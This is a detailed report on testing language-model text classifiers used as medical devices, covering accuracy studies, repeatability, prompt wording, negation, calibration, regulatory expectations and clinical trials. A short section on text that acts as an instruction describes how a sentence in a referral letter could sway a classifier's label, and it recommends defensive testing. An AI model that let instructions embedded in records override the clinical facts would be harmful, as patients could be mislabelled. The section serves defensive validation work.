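The maker can calculate the hospital's positive predictive value from the enriched study's sensitivity and specificity, but the result will be imprecise. With only 960 non-cases, the interval for specificity runs from about 95.7% to 97.9%. At 2% prevalence, that uncertainty alone puts the positive predictive value between 31% and 48%. Clinicians would review about half as many false alarms at the upper end of that range as at the lower end, so adding non-cases to the study may be worth the work.

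If the maker looks for test cases by searching an archive for phrases such as "suspicious nodule", it will mostly find clearly worded reports. Suppose the search finds 90% of true cases, and the classifier flags 97% of those but only 60% of the rest, which are vaguely worded. The measured sensitivity would be 97%, but the sensitivity in hospitals would be about 93%. To correct for this, the maker can add a random sample of the reports that the search did not pick out and give them more weight in the analysis. Because of that extra weight, the result could change considerably if the classifier misses a few cases in the sample, so the sample cannot be too small.

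### Results for subgroups

The FDA asks for results broken down by patient sex, age, race and ethnicity, and by disease characteristics, hospital and equipment. Radiology reports often omit a patient's ethnicity, so the maker may have to obtain it from the wider medical record or explain why it could not. Separate results for dictated reports and those written from a template would also make sense for a text classifier.

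Suppose the 240 cases come equally from four hospitals, and the classifier flags 226 of them:

| Group | Cases flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 59 of 60 | 98.3% | 91.1%–99.7% |
| Hospital 4 | 49 of 60 | 81.7% | 70.1%–89.4% |
| Patients under 40 | 11 of 12 | 91.7% | 64.6%–98.5% |
| All cases | 226 of 240 | 94.2% | 90.4%–96.5% |

The product passes overall even though it misses nearly one case in five at hospital 4, where the whole interval is below 90%. Perhaps the radiologists there write terse reports of a kind that was rare in the training data. A hospital with similar reports would want to know this before buying.

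The result for younger patients is close to the overall figure, but it is based on only 12 cases, so the software could be performing excellently or missing a third of cases. Cardamone and colleagues had the same problem with rare categories. GPT-4 correctly classified all six terms for somatisation (physical symptoms linked to mental distress), but the confidence interval ran from 61% to 100%.

The FDA asks for reasonable numbers in each subgroup, but does not expect every subgroup to be large enough for a formal test. If the maker claims something specific about a subgroup, the FDA asks for adequate statistical power to support it. Among 20 subgroups, on average one 95% confidence interval will miss the true value by chance, so a poor result in one subgroup may need a second study before the maker can explain it.

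### Why a single score can mislead

Sakai and Lam found that all 65 studies in their review used accuracy-related measures. Such scores can be high even when a classifier does poorly on the less common label. Cardamone and colleagues reported an overall F1 score of 93% for GPT-4 in separating mental from physical health terms. It identified 96% of the physical health terms but only 81% of the mental health terms, which were the focus of the research. The overall score is a weighted average, so it mostly reflects performance on physical health terms, which made up 81% of the total.

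Enrichment also raises the F1 score, which depends partly on positive predictive value. The improved nodule classifier would have an F1 score of 92% in the enriched sample and 56% at the hospital's prevalence. Two makers could therefore publish very different scores for equally good products.

The IMDRF draft includes both accuracy and F1 among its examples of common measures. The FDA's list for diagnostic devices with yes-or-no outputs omits both and includes sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios, which compare how often a result occurs in people with and without the condition. The FDA also says labelling should give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. For the nodule classifier, the most useful summary for a hospital would be the numbers of missed cases and false alarms, with their confidence intervals, and the positive predictive value at the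 hospital's own prevalence.

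## Testing for failures particular to language models

A classifier can pass a well-run accuracy study and still label the same report differently the next day, mistake a resolved nodule for a current one, or support its label with a sentence that is not in the report. An overall sensitivity figure can hide these failures, so the manufacturer has to test for each one separately.

### Different answers to the same text

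A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one, usually with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so it should give the same text the same label every time. In practice, the labels from models on a supplier's servers still vary.

The AI company Thinking Machines reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a model can give different outputs for the same text mainly because the load on the server varies. Servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on the load and can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round the results of additions, a different order can give a slightly different total. If "flag" and "do not flag" are almost equally probable, that difference may decide the label. A maker that runs the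 model itself has more control over this variation. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, two open models gave identical results in three runs once the researchers fixed the random seed, while the results from a hosted Gemini model, whose seed could not be fixed, varied slightly.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, turned the questionnaire scores of 2,258 students into short written profiles. They asked each of two models ten times whether each student would screen positive for depression. GPT-5.4 mini changed its answer at least once for 23.6% of students, and Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer or gave an unusable one for 1.5%. The models' F1 scores, averaged over both labels, were nearly the same (73% and 74%), so an accuracy study would not have revealed this difference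 in consistency. The two models' prompts contained different numbers of examples, which may explain part of the difference.

Setting the temperature to zero only slightly reduced how often the GPT model's answers changed. In a subsample of 400 students with five calls each, 15.5% of its answers changed, compared with 16.5% at the usual setting of 0.1. The changes clustered near the threshold. The label changed for all 47 students whose median probability was within 5 points of 50%, but for only 51 of the 1,497 who were at least 20 points away. Catching 90% of the unstable cases by sending borderline ones to a person would have meant referring a third of all students. Taking a majority vote of the ten answers barely improved accuracy.

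In *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated*, GPT-5.2 gave different labels on repeated runs to about 4.6% of the files in biomedical repositories. Such rates are hard to compare across studies because the more runs a study includes, the more changes it will find. If a classifier flags a report in nine out of ten runs, the report counts as unstable over the ten, but two of those runs picked at random would agree on it 80% of the time.

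### A worked repeatability test

Suppose the maker of the nodule classifier takes 500 reports, 100 of which are true cases, and runs each one ten times with the same model version, prompt and settings. It spreads the 5,000 calls over several days and times of day, because server load matters, and makes sure the system does not simply return a stored answer. The results are invented:

| | Flagged every time | Never flagged | Changed label | Total |
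|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs follow-up | 88 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not | 8 | 380 | 12 | 400 |
| Total | 96 | 382 | 22 | 500 |

Across the ten runs, the label changed at least once for 22 of the 500 reports, or 4.4% (95% interval 2.9% to 6.6%). Sensitivity ranged from 93% to 97%, with a mean of 95%. The maker should report the range as well as the mean.

Running the classifier repeatedly on the same cases does not increase the number of cases. In ten runs on 100 true cases, the classifier flagged the case 950 times out of 1,000. Treating these results as 1,000 separate cases would give a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 93.5% to 96.2%, which is too narrow. With only 100 cases, the interval for a single run that flags 95 of them is 88.8% to 97.8%.

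At these rates, the classifier would miss about ten of the hospital group's 200 true cases a month. It would miss four of them however often it ran. The other six come from the unstable group, which the classifier flags 70% of the time on average, so another run might have caught them. The maker could run the classifier ten times on every report and flag the report if any run flags it. Sensitivity would rise to 98%, but specificity would fall from 97% to 95%, adding about 196 false alarms a month to catch those six cases. That version would also be a different product and would need its own accuracy study.

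Kappa can also mislead when it measures agreement between repeated runs. In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, GPT-4 gave the same answer in all three runs for 84.2% of structured reports, yet kappa was slightly below zero because nearly all the answers were the same label. The share of reports whose answer changed between runs is easier to interpret.

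### The wording of the prompt

Two prompts that mean the same to a clinician can produce different labels, often because both leave out an instruction that affects the label, such as how to classify a nodule whose next scan is already booked. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) examined missing instructions as a cause of these differences and found that adding worked examples to the prompt was the most consistent remedy.

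To test whether the wording of the prompt affects the labels, the maker runs several versions of it on the same development reports and counts the labels that differ. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used at least five versions for each task, with paraphrases written by another language model. The maker also has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.2's labels differed on 8–9% of the repository files when the prompting strategy changed, but on 4.6% when nothing changed, so perhaps half of the apparent effect of the prompt was chance.

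A prompt that improves performance on one label can worsen it on another. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, a study of suicide-risk assessment, prompts with worked examples produced the best agreement with experts on low-risk cases, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while instructions alone scored 0.39. On high-risk cases, instructions alone did best, scoring 0.67. A manufacturer that chose a prompt by its average score could choose one that performs worse for the patients in most danger.

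The prompt in a finished classifier is fixed, and clinicians never see it. Testing other prompts therefore mainly shows how much the measured accuracy depends on the manufacturer's wording.

The wording of records varies in clinical use. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with clinicians on triage recommendations and varied how patients described their symptoms. GPT-4o started at 91.7% accuracy, slightly above the clinicians' 90.5%, but lost about 10 points when patients used colourful language. Qwen2.5-32B lost about 16 points. Both models are now old. Radiologists rarely write colourfully, so the result matters more for software that reads patients' messages, or referral letters that quote them, than for software that reads radiology reports.

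Makers can generate such variations automatically, but a clinician should check them. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, lists rewordings that are meant to preserve the meaning, such as changing "5 mg" to "five mg". One of them changes a recommendation to start insulin immediately into an immediate recommendation to start insulin. The second version no longer says when to start the insulin, so a classifier might be right to give the two sentences different urgency labels.

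### Negation, history and uncertainty

The word "nodule" appears in many reports of patients who have no nodule. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a rule that looks for words such as "no" within 50 characters of each finding. Such a rule would miss the negation in "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, pneumothorax or suspicious nodule", because "No" is more than 50 characters from "nodule". It could also wrongly mark the nodule as absent in "No change in the 9 mm nodule".

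A language model can use the whole sentence but may still misclassify findings described in uncertain terms. *High-Fidelity Pseudo-label Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) scored two trained classifiers separately on findings that radiology reports described as present, absent or uncertain. Both did well on the definite findings. On the uncertain ones, the newer classifier had an F1 score of 85% and the older one 80%.

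The nodule classifier's maker could build a set of test phrases from its labelling guide:

| Phrase in the report | Correct label | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "No suspicious nodule" | Do not flag | Ignoring "no" |
| "The nodule seen in March has resolved" | Do not flag | Treating history as current |
| "A small nodule cannot be excluded; repeat CT advised" | Flag | Treating doubt as absence |
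| "No change in the 9 mm nodule; repeat CT in six months" | Flag | Applying "no" to the nodule |

Phrases on their own are too easy a test, so the maker should put them in full reports. A good design uses pairs of reports that differ only in the phrase that decides the label, and counts a pair as correct only if the classifier labels both reports correctly. A program that flagged every mention of a nodule would get half of the reports right but none of the pairs. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) defines changes that would suit this test, including reversed negations, swapped left and right, and altered measurements.

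A classifier's overall score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 500 of the 9,800 non-case reports each month mention a nodule only to say it has gone, and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of them. Those 150 reports would make up about half of its 294 false alarms, but its specificity would still be 97%.

### Copied notes, new templates and other languages

Clinicians often paste an earlier note into a new one, so a line such as "needs CT in three months" can stay in the record long after the patient has had the scan. The manufacturer can test whether such text misleads the classifier by adding old paragraphs to reports with known labels and checking whether its output changes. The test should include records in which the recommended scan was never done, because a classifier that ignored all copied text would miss those patients.

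The closest evidence concerns irrelevant text in general. Alkaeed summarises an earlier experiment in which adding distracting sentences lowered performance by 20% for a Llama 2 model and 38% for a Mistral model, while GPT-4 was more stable. All three models are several generations old.

A new report template can cause errors even when the clinical findings are the same. Some templates print a checklist of findings in every report, so "nodule" appears whether or not the patient has one. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that process both images and text with four equivalent prompts, each in a different style of clinical documentation. Predictions varied substantially, especially for the weaker models, which became even less stable when given long patient histories. The experiment changed the prompt rather than the record, so it is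 only indirect evidence of what a new report template would do.

The maker can test whether a hospital's report template changes the software's labels by putting the same findings into each hospital's template and comparing the results. For a new language, the maker can run a similar quick check on machine-translated reports. But these lack the abbreviations and habits of local radiologists, so they cannot replace real reports.

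### Invented quotations and misplaced confidence

The follow-up assistant shows the clinician the sentence behind its suggestion. If a language model writes out that sentence instead of copying it from its position in the record, it may alter or invent words. Testers can check for this by searching the record for the exact quotation. *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction* reports such a test on veterinary records. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's quotations met the study's rules on exact wording and format slightly more often than people's did, but at 0.5 and 1 they met them less often than people's.

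Software can search every report for the quotations attributed to it and hide any that do not appear there, which makes fabricated quotations one of the easier failures to control. An exact quotation can still mislead, as when "suspicious nodule" is taken from "no suspicious nodule". Clinicians therefore also need to check whether each quotation in a sample supports its label.

A confidence figure is harder to check because no single report can prove it wrong. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the reports it rates as 80% likely to be cases, about 80% are. Models that state their own confidence may be poorly calibrated. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They mostly answered 5, so a clinician could not use the ratings to pick out the doubtful cases.

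The models that Yang and colleagues tested overestimated students' chances of screening positive. The calibration results imply that when GPT-5.4 mini gave a student a 50% chance, the true chance was about 33%. When Gemini gave 50%, it was about 28%. The manufacturer can correct such estimates with separate development data and then test the correction on new reports.

The correction depends on how common the condition is. If the maker calibrated the nodule classifier on the enriched sample, in which 20% of reports were cases, a stated probability of 50% would correspond to an actual probability of about 8% in a hospital where 2% of reports are cases. A clinician who relied on the stated probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of more than six.

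### Test text the model has already seen

Suppliers train general-purpose models on enormous collections of text, which may include public test sets and their answers. A model can then score well by recalling answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, guarded against this by adding 90 unpublished rare-disease cases to 518 public exam questions. Their study measured consistency, so it does not show how much earlier exposure to test questions raises accuracy.

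The best way to avoid testing a model on reports it was trained on is to use private reports written after the supplier finished training it. If only older reports are available, the maker can compare the model's accuracy on public and private sets. Much higher accuracy on the public set suggests that the model was trained on those reports, though they may also be easier to classify. The maker can also give the model the first half of a report and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A model that does not may still have been trained on the report, because models can learn from text without being able to reproduce it.

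If developers send private test reports to a supplier's server while adjusting the prompt, the supplier might use them to train a later version of the model unless the contract forbids it.

### Text that acts as an instruction

A language model receives the prompt and the medical record together as text, so it may treat a sentence in the record as an instruction. Someone could add such a sentence deliberately, but ordinary records can also contain one. For example, a referral letter that asks the reader to treat the case as urgent might lead the classifier to label it "urgent" whatever the symptoms are.

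The maker should test matched records with and without text of this kind and show that the label follows the clinical facts. Security testers who did not build the product should also try to influence it. The maker should also show that the software accepts only permitted labels and sends any other output to a person. Tests cannot cover every possible sentence, but the damage is limited if the classifier can only assign a label and has no access to other systems.

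### Which tests regulators ask for

Regulators name few of these tests. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a briefing by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices refers to repeatability and reproducibility studies as a way to quantify uncertainty in a device's output. The MDR requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability. Neither the FDA draft nor the MDR limits how many labels may change.

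| Failure | Asked for by name? | Nearest requirement or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the same text | Yes | The MDR and the FDA's draft both refer to repeatability |
| Wording of the prompt | Implied | The FDA definition that Shyr and colleagues quote covers agreement under different conditions set in advance, but does not mention prompts |
| Negation, history and uncertainty | No | The FDA suggests subgroups by patient, site and equipment, not by language |
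| Copied-forward notes | Implied | Test data should represent real use |
| New template or language | Implied | The FDA asks for results by site and instructions for checking that a hospital's data are compatible |
| Invented quotations | Implied | The US exemption for decision support requires that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation |
| Misplaced confidence | Implied | The FDA asks makers to explain any extra figures shown with the output |
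| Test text seen in pretraining | Implied | The FDA wants test data that are independent of training data and kept from developers |
| Text that acts as an instruction | Implied | The AI Act requires protection, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause mistakes |

A maker could therefore submit a file that follows the FDA's draft closely but contains no negation test. An FDA reviewer or notified body can still ask for one, and should if the product reads radiology reports, but may not tell the maker in advance.

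### A supplier's undisclosed training data

The FDA recommends that submissions describe how the maker collected both training and test data, including the names of the clinical sites. A maker that builds on another company's model can rarely do this for the data used to train that model. It therefore cannot prove that its test reports were absent from that data, or predict which kinds of patient are rare in it.

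A good accuracy study makes up for much of this. If the classifier finds 95% of nodules in recent, private reports from suitable hospitals, that result is valid whatever data the supplier used for training. The main gap in such a study is rare situations. If one report in 5,000 concerns a nodule in a transplant patient, a study of 12,000 consecutive reports will contain only two or three. A maker that knew the training data included hardly any such patients could add more of their reports to the test or exclude transplant patients from the intended purpose.

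*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) proposes a way to manage these risks under the MDR. Makers normally define the intended purpose first, then estimate, reduce and monitor the risks that follow from it. Onitiu and colleagues argue that this does not work for a model with broad abilities, because people can create new purposes through how they use it, and attempts to fix one error can introduce others. They want makers to start by exploring which tasks the model handles safely, what trade-offs each fix creates and which errors remain, then use these findings to refine the intended purpose.

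The nodule classifier's maker might find that extra examples in the prompt stop it from flagging resolved nodules but make it miss vaguely described ones. The maker would record that trade-off and decide whether to narrow the product's purpose or accept more false alarms.

The proposal fits open-ended tools better than narrow classifiers. Its main example lets a family doctor upload chest X-rays and type questions about them, and many of the difficulties arise because the doctor can ask anything. A classifier with a fixed prompt and two permitted labels avoids most of them. The advice to explore before defining the purpose is still useful, since the failures above are hard to guess from a description of the product.

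Exploring a model cannot replace information from its supplier. Onitiu and colleagues conclude that analysing a third-party model as software of unknown provenance will require new documentation and transparency duties for its supplier. Lenz notes that the FDA's discussion paper includes questions on a voluntary alternative, "device master files" for general-purpose models. An open model would let the device maker control the version and the server, but companies that publish a model's weights often still keep its training data secret.

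## Clinical validation with clinicians and patients

An accurate label helps a patient only if it changes what somebody does. For example, a clinician has to see the flag, believe it and order a scan. The patient then has to attend, and the scan has to reveal something that doctors can treat better if they find it sooner. Accuracy studies don't measure these steps, so makers and hospitals also test the software in clinical care or in conditions close to it. The designs range from running the software without showing clinicians its output to randomised trials.

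### From flag to treatment

The hypothetical nodule classifier produces 184 true flags and 294 false alarms a month. Over 22 working days, that is about 22 flags a day, of which eight are true. At five minutes each, the flags take about 40 hours a month to review, with about 25 of those hours spent on false alarms. Finding early cancers may justify that time, but a clinician who has just rejected ten flags in a row may read the next one less carefully.

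Most of the true flags also concern patients the hospital's doctors would have followed up anyway. If the doctors lose track of a quarter of true cases, as in the earlier example, as few as 34 of the 184 flags concern patients they would have missed. Suppose clinicians open 90% of flags and agree with 90% of the true ones they open, and 80% of those patients come for the scan. Then 22 of the 34 patients get scanned. *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, a national study, found a 3.6% risk of lung cancer in the year after a nodule diagnosis. At that rate, we would expect less than one cancer a month among the 22 patients, though the risk may be higher among nodules that need follow-up. If clinicians tire of false alarms and open only 60% of flags, the number of patients scanned falls to 15, even though the classifier is just as accurate.

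Real programmes also process many reports for each patient who receives further care. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Safety Net for Incidentally Identified Lung Nodules*, software processed 76,507 radiology reports at one US centre and identified 389 incidental nodules. A nodule expert checked the records two weeks later and found no documented follow-up for 117 of the nodules (30%). After the clinicians were contacted, there were 43 additional appointments and three procedures. Two weeks is a short time for a condition that doctors often follow over months, and without a comparison group it is unclear how many of the 43 patients would have had an appointment anyway.

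### Silent running on live data

In silent running, or shadow deployment, the software processes live records but nobody sees its output. This exposes problems that tests on archived records miss, such as notes that are half written when the software reads them. It cannot show how clinicians would respond to the output.

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, tested a sepsis alert called COMPOSER-LLM. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. An existing model scores each emergency patient's risk every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data, and a score above 0.75 triggers an alert. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs and symptoms, and a calculator uses them to rank 19 possible conditions. The alert then goes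 out only if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The team first tested the system on stored records, then ran it silently for six weeks in two emergency departments in San Diego. The live test covered 754 visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis.

| | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records, structured data only | 72.9% | 22.6% |
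| Stored records, with notes | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| Live data, structured data only | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| Live data, with notes | 70.8% | 58.2% |

Reading the notes more than doubled the positive predictive value with almost no loss of sensitivity, and the gain persisted on live data. But the study included only patients whose score passed 0.5 at least once, so it did not count patients with sepsis whom the first model missed entirely. It also counted an alert for a patient with sepsis as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if severe sepsis came first. In use, a nurse would receive the alert in either case, so the true share of false alarms is probably higher than the table suggests.

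Two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert went out. Shashikumar and colleagues take this as a sign that even false alarms can be useful. That may be right, but for mid-range scores the system checks for that suspicion before it sends an alert, so the finding partly follows from the system's design.

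A hospital can, and should, also use silent running to check a product before buying it. A 2021 external validation of a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of record systems, found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to Shashikumar and colleagues. A hospital that had run the model silently for a few weeks could have found similar results before any nurse had to answer an alert.

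Much of the research on text classifiers never reaches clinical validation. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies, published up to February 2024, of software that sorts referral letters to specialists. All ten used old letters, and only two added a prospective test. One system was in live use at a hospital in Chile, where staff could choose to use it to correct human misclassifications. Seven of the studies reported high accuracy compared with manual sorting, but *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, which compared 23 language models, calls manual triage an imperfect standard.

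### Clinicians with and without the tool

A reader study gives clinicians cases with known answers and compares their decisions with and without the software. The same clinicians can work under both conditions, some weeks apart so that they forget the cases, or researchers can randomly assign each clinician to one condition. The design is quick and puts no patient at risk. Its weakness is that participants know they are being assessed and don't face the time pressure of a clinic.

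Even so, it can show that good output does not guarantee good decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through standard diagnostic cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that the model, GPT-4, performed well by itself. GPT-4 is now old, and the task was open-ended diagnosis, but an accurate nodule flag could also fail to change decisions.

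### Automation bias and planted errors

The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. With the nodule classifier, an error of commission leads to an unnecessary scan, while an error of omission could leave a cancer untreated.

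Researchers test for automation bias by deliberately including wrong labels. Ordinary accuracy figures can't be used to detect it, because a clinician who agrees with a correct label may have checked it or simply accepted it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

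Training does not seem to remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis worked through six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the other half. These scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was probably larger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

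A study of the nodule classifier should include that missing group. Its participants could be the referring doctors, who receive all their patients' reports, flagged or not. Each report would appear to some doctors with the right label, to others with the wrong one and to a third group with no software at all. Suppose doctors arrange follow-up for 90% of true cases without the software, for 97% when the software flags the case, and for 70% when it is in use but stays silent. If the classifier's sensitivity is *s*, the share of true cases followed up is:

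0.97*s* + 0.70(1 − *s*)

At a sensitivity of 92%, this comes to 94.8%, so the software helps overall even though it makes doctors worse at spotting the cases it misses. Below a sensitivity of about 74%, doctors would do better without it. This calculation assumes that the cases the classifier misses are no harder for doctors to spot. A product that helps at the hospitals in its accuracy study could therefore do harm at a hospital whose reports it classifies poorly.

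Planting errors in the care of real patients would be unethical, so live studies have to test indirectly whether doctors accept the software's output uncritically. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested whether an algorithm could distinguish between notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment and notes by those who had not. The algorithm did little better than chance, which the researchers call compelling evidence that the doctors were not just adopting the chatbot's text. But the result would be the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

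### Before-and-after studies

Once software is in use, the simplest study compares patients' care before and after its introduction. Such a study takes place in real clinical practice and can include many patients, but other changes over the same period may explain the result.

Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*, studied a neural network that reads hospital notes for signs of opioid use disorder. When a clinician opens the record of a high-risk patient, an alert recommends a consultation with an addiction specialist. The study covered 51,760 hospital stays at the University of Wisconsin and compared eight months with the software to the same months of the two previous years.

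The share of patients who saw an addiction specialist rose from 1.35% to 1.51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study still met its main goal of showing that consultations had not become meaningfully rarer. But doctors could still request consultations as before, so the study could have met this goal even if everyone had ignored the software. The software produced 4,328 alerts during 157 hospital stays, and clinicians dismissed about nine in ten of them without recording a reason.

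Among patients who saw an addiction specialist, the share readmitted to hospital within 30 days fell from 13.7% to 7.9%, which Afshar and colleagues estimate as about 16 readmissions avoided. But only 34 of the 267 consultations in the later period came directly through the alert. At the old rate, about five of those 34 patients would have been readmitted, so preventing all five would explain less than a third of the fall. Afshar and colleagues suggest that repeated alerts also reminded staff of the service. A change in the mix of patients seeing the specialists is at least as plausible, and readmissions across the whole hospital did not change.

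Studies of nodule programmes have a related weakness. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines*, a systematic review, found that 11 studies reported whether patients completed follow-up, the most common outcome, but only two reported the odds of diagnosing cancer early. Every study in the review favoured the intervention, so unsuccessful programmes may have gone unpublished.

### Randomised trials

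Randomisation addresses most of these rival explanations because the groups then differ only by chance and in whether they have the software. Researchers usually randomise clinicians or clinics instead of patients, because a doctor who sees the software's flags for one patient may start to treat the next one differently.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya, where clinical officers provide much of the primary care. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. For half of them, GPT-4o read each consultation record, marked it green, yellow or red according to how serious any problem was, and gave advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, including return visits for unresolved symptoms and unplanned emergency care.

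Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the software and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The trial also shows that the problem lay in how clinical officers responded to the software's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinical officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their response was clinically justified in only 28%. The software did improve the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes that experts rated.

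Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect on the care doctors gave, or at least on what they recorded, in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*. They randomised 66 emergency doctors in San Diego. A small language model read the records of patients with sepsis at discharge and classified their care as passing or failing a national quality measure. One group of doctors then received prompt feedback by email, while the other had the usual system, which samples 20 cases a month and reports three to four months later. Among 301 patients, compliance with the measure was 82.9% with prompt feedback and 70.1% without it.

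Much of the gain came from a requirement to give a set volume of fluid, which doctors can also meet by recording a good reason to give less. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to show whether the classifier affected either. Experts checked every case and made the final decision on compliance, so the trial tested the classifier only under expert supervision.

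However, alerts can save lives. The review of decision support in internal medicine describes a randomised trial of 15,965 patients in which software analysed electrocardiograms and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. No trial of a text classifier described here has shown a comparable benefit.

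### How large a nodule trial would be

The nodule classifier's maker could run the software for every doctor in a trial but show the flags to only half of them, then compare how many correctly flagged patients received timely follow-up. With 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

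If follow-up rises from 75% (*p*₁) to 85% (*p*₂), *n* is 247 patients per group. Patients of the same doctor tend to receive similar care, so the Kenyan team multiplied its sample by 1.5. The same adjustment here gives about 740 patients across both groups, the number of true flags in four months. The maker would also have to check a sample of unflagged reports, because this comparison would not detect omission errors.

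In the Danish study, 7% of patients died within a year of a nodule diagnosis. A trial to detect whether the software cut that to 6.5% would need about 118,000 patients, and the hospital group would take more than 50 years to supply them. Even that reduction is optimistic, since only about 0.9% of patients would both have lung cancer and be lost to follow-up.

### Reporting guidelines

Readers can judge such studies only by what the researchers disclose. For example, they can see that the counting rule for COMPOSER-LLM was uneven only because the paper describes it. TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting checklist for studies that develop or test language models in health care, and it covers details such as the model version and the prompts. DECIDE-AI is for small, early studies of AI decision support in live use. Researchers who follow it report how closely users followed the advice, what errors occurred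 and how the software changed during the study. Full trials have a separate guideline, CONSORT-AI, which Agweyu and colleagues followed. All three concern reporting, so a study can comply with one and still have a weak design.

### When regulators expect prospective data

Neither the EU nor the US requires a randomised trial for every text classifier. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group may expect a prospective study of software that affects patients' care. It accepts retrospective analysis only if the maker has enough good data from the patients the product is meant for. If stored data do not cover the full variety of inputs, a prospective study can fill the gap. For example, a maker with no stored reports from small rural hospitals might have to collect some.

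The group also allows a maker to start with a limited claim and develop further ones using data from real-world use. The maker of the nodule classifier could first sell it as software that reliably flags reports, then add a claim of earlier diagnosis once there was evidence for it.

In the US, stored cases may be enough for a 510(k), and even a De Novo request may not require the maker to track whether patients recover. The maker of image-based triage software, for example, can instead show that a specialist looks at the scan sooner.

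### Whether trials should come before sale

The argument for requiring trials before clinical use is that accuracy has not reliably predicted benefit to patients. In Kenya, experts approved of nearly all the red-alert advice they reviewed, but patients did not measurably benefit. Trials can also reveal harms, such as omission errors, that appear only when people use the software. Once a product is on sale, its maker has little reason to pay for a trial that might show it does not work, and hospitals that have bought it may not want to switch it off for a control group.

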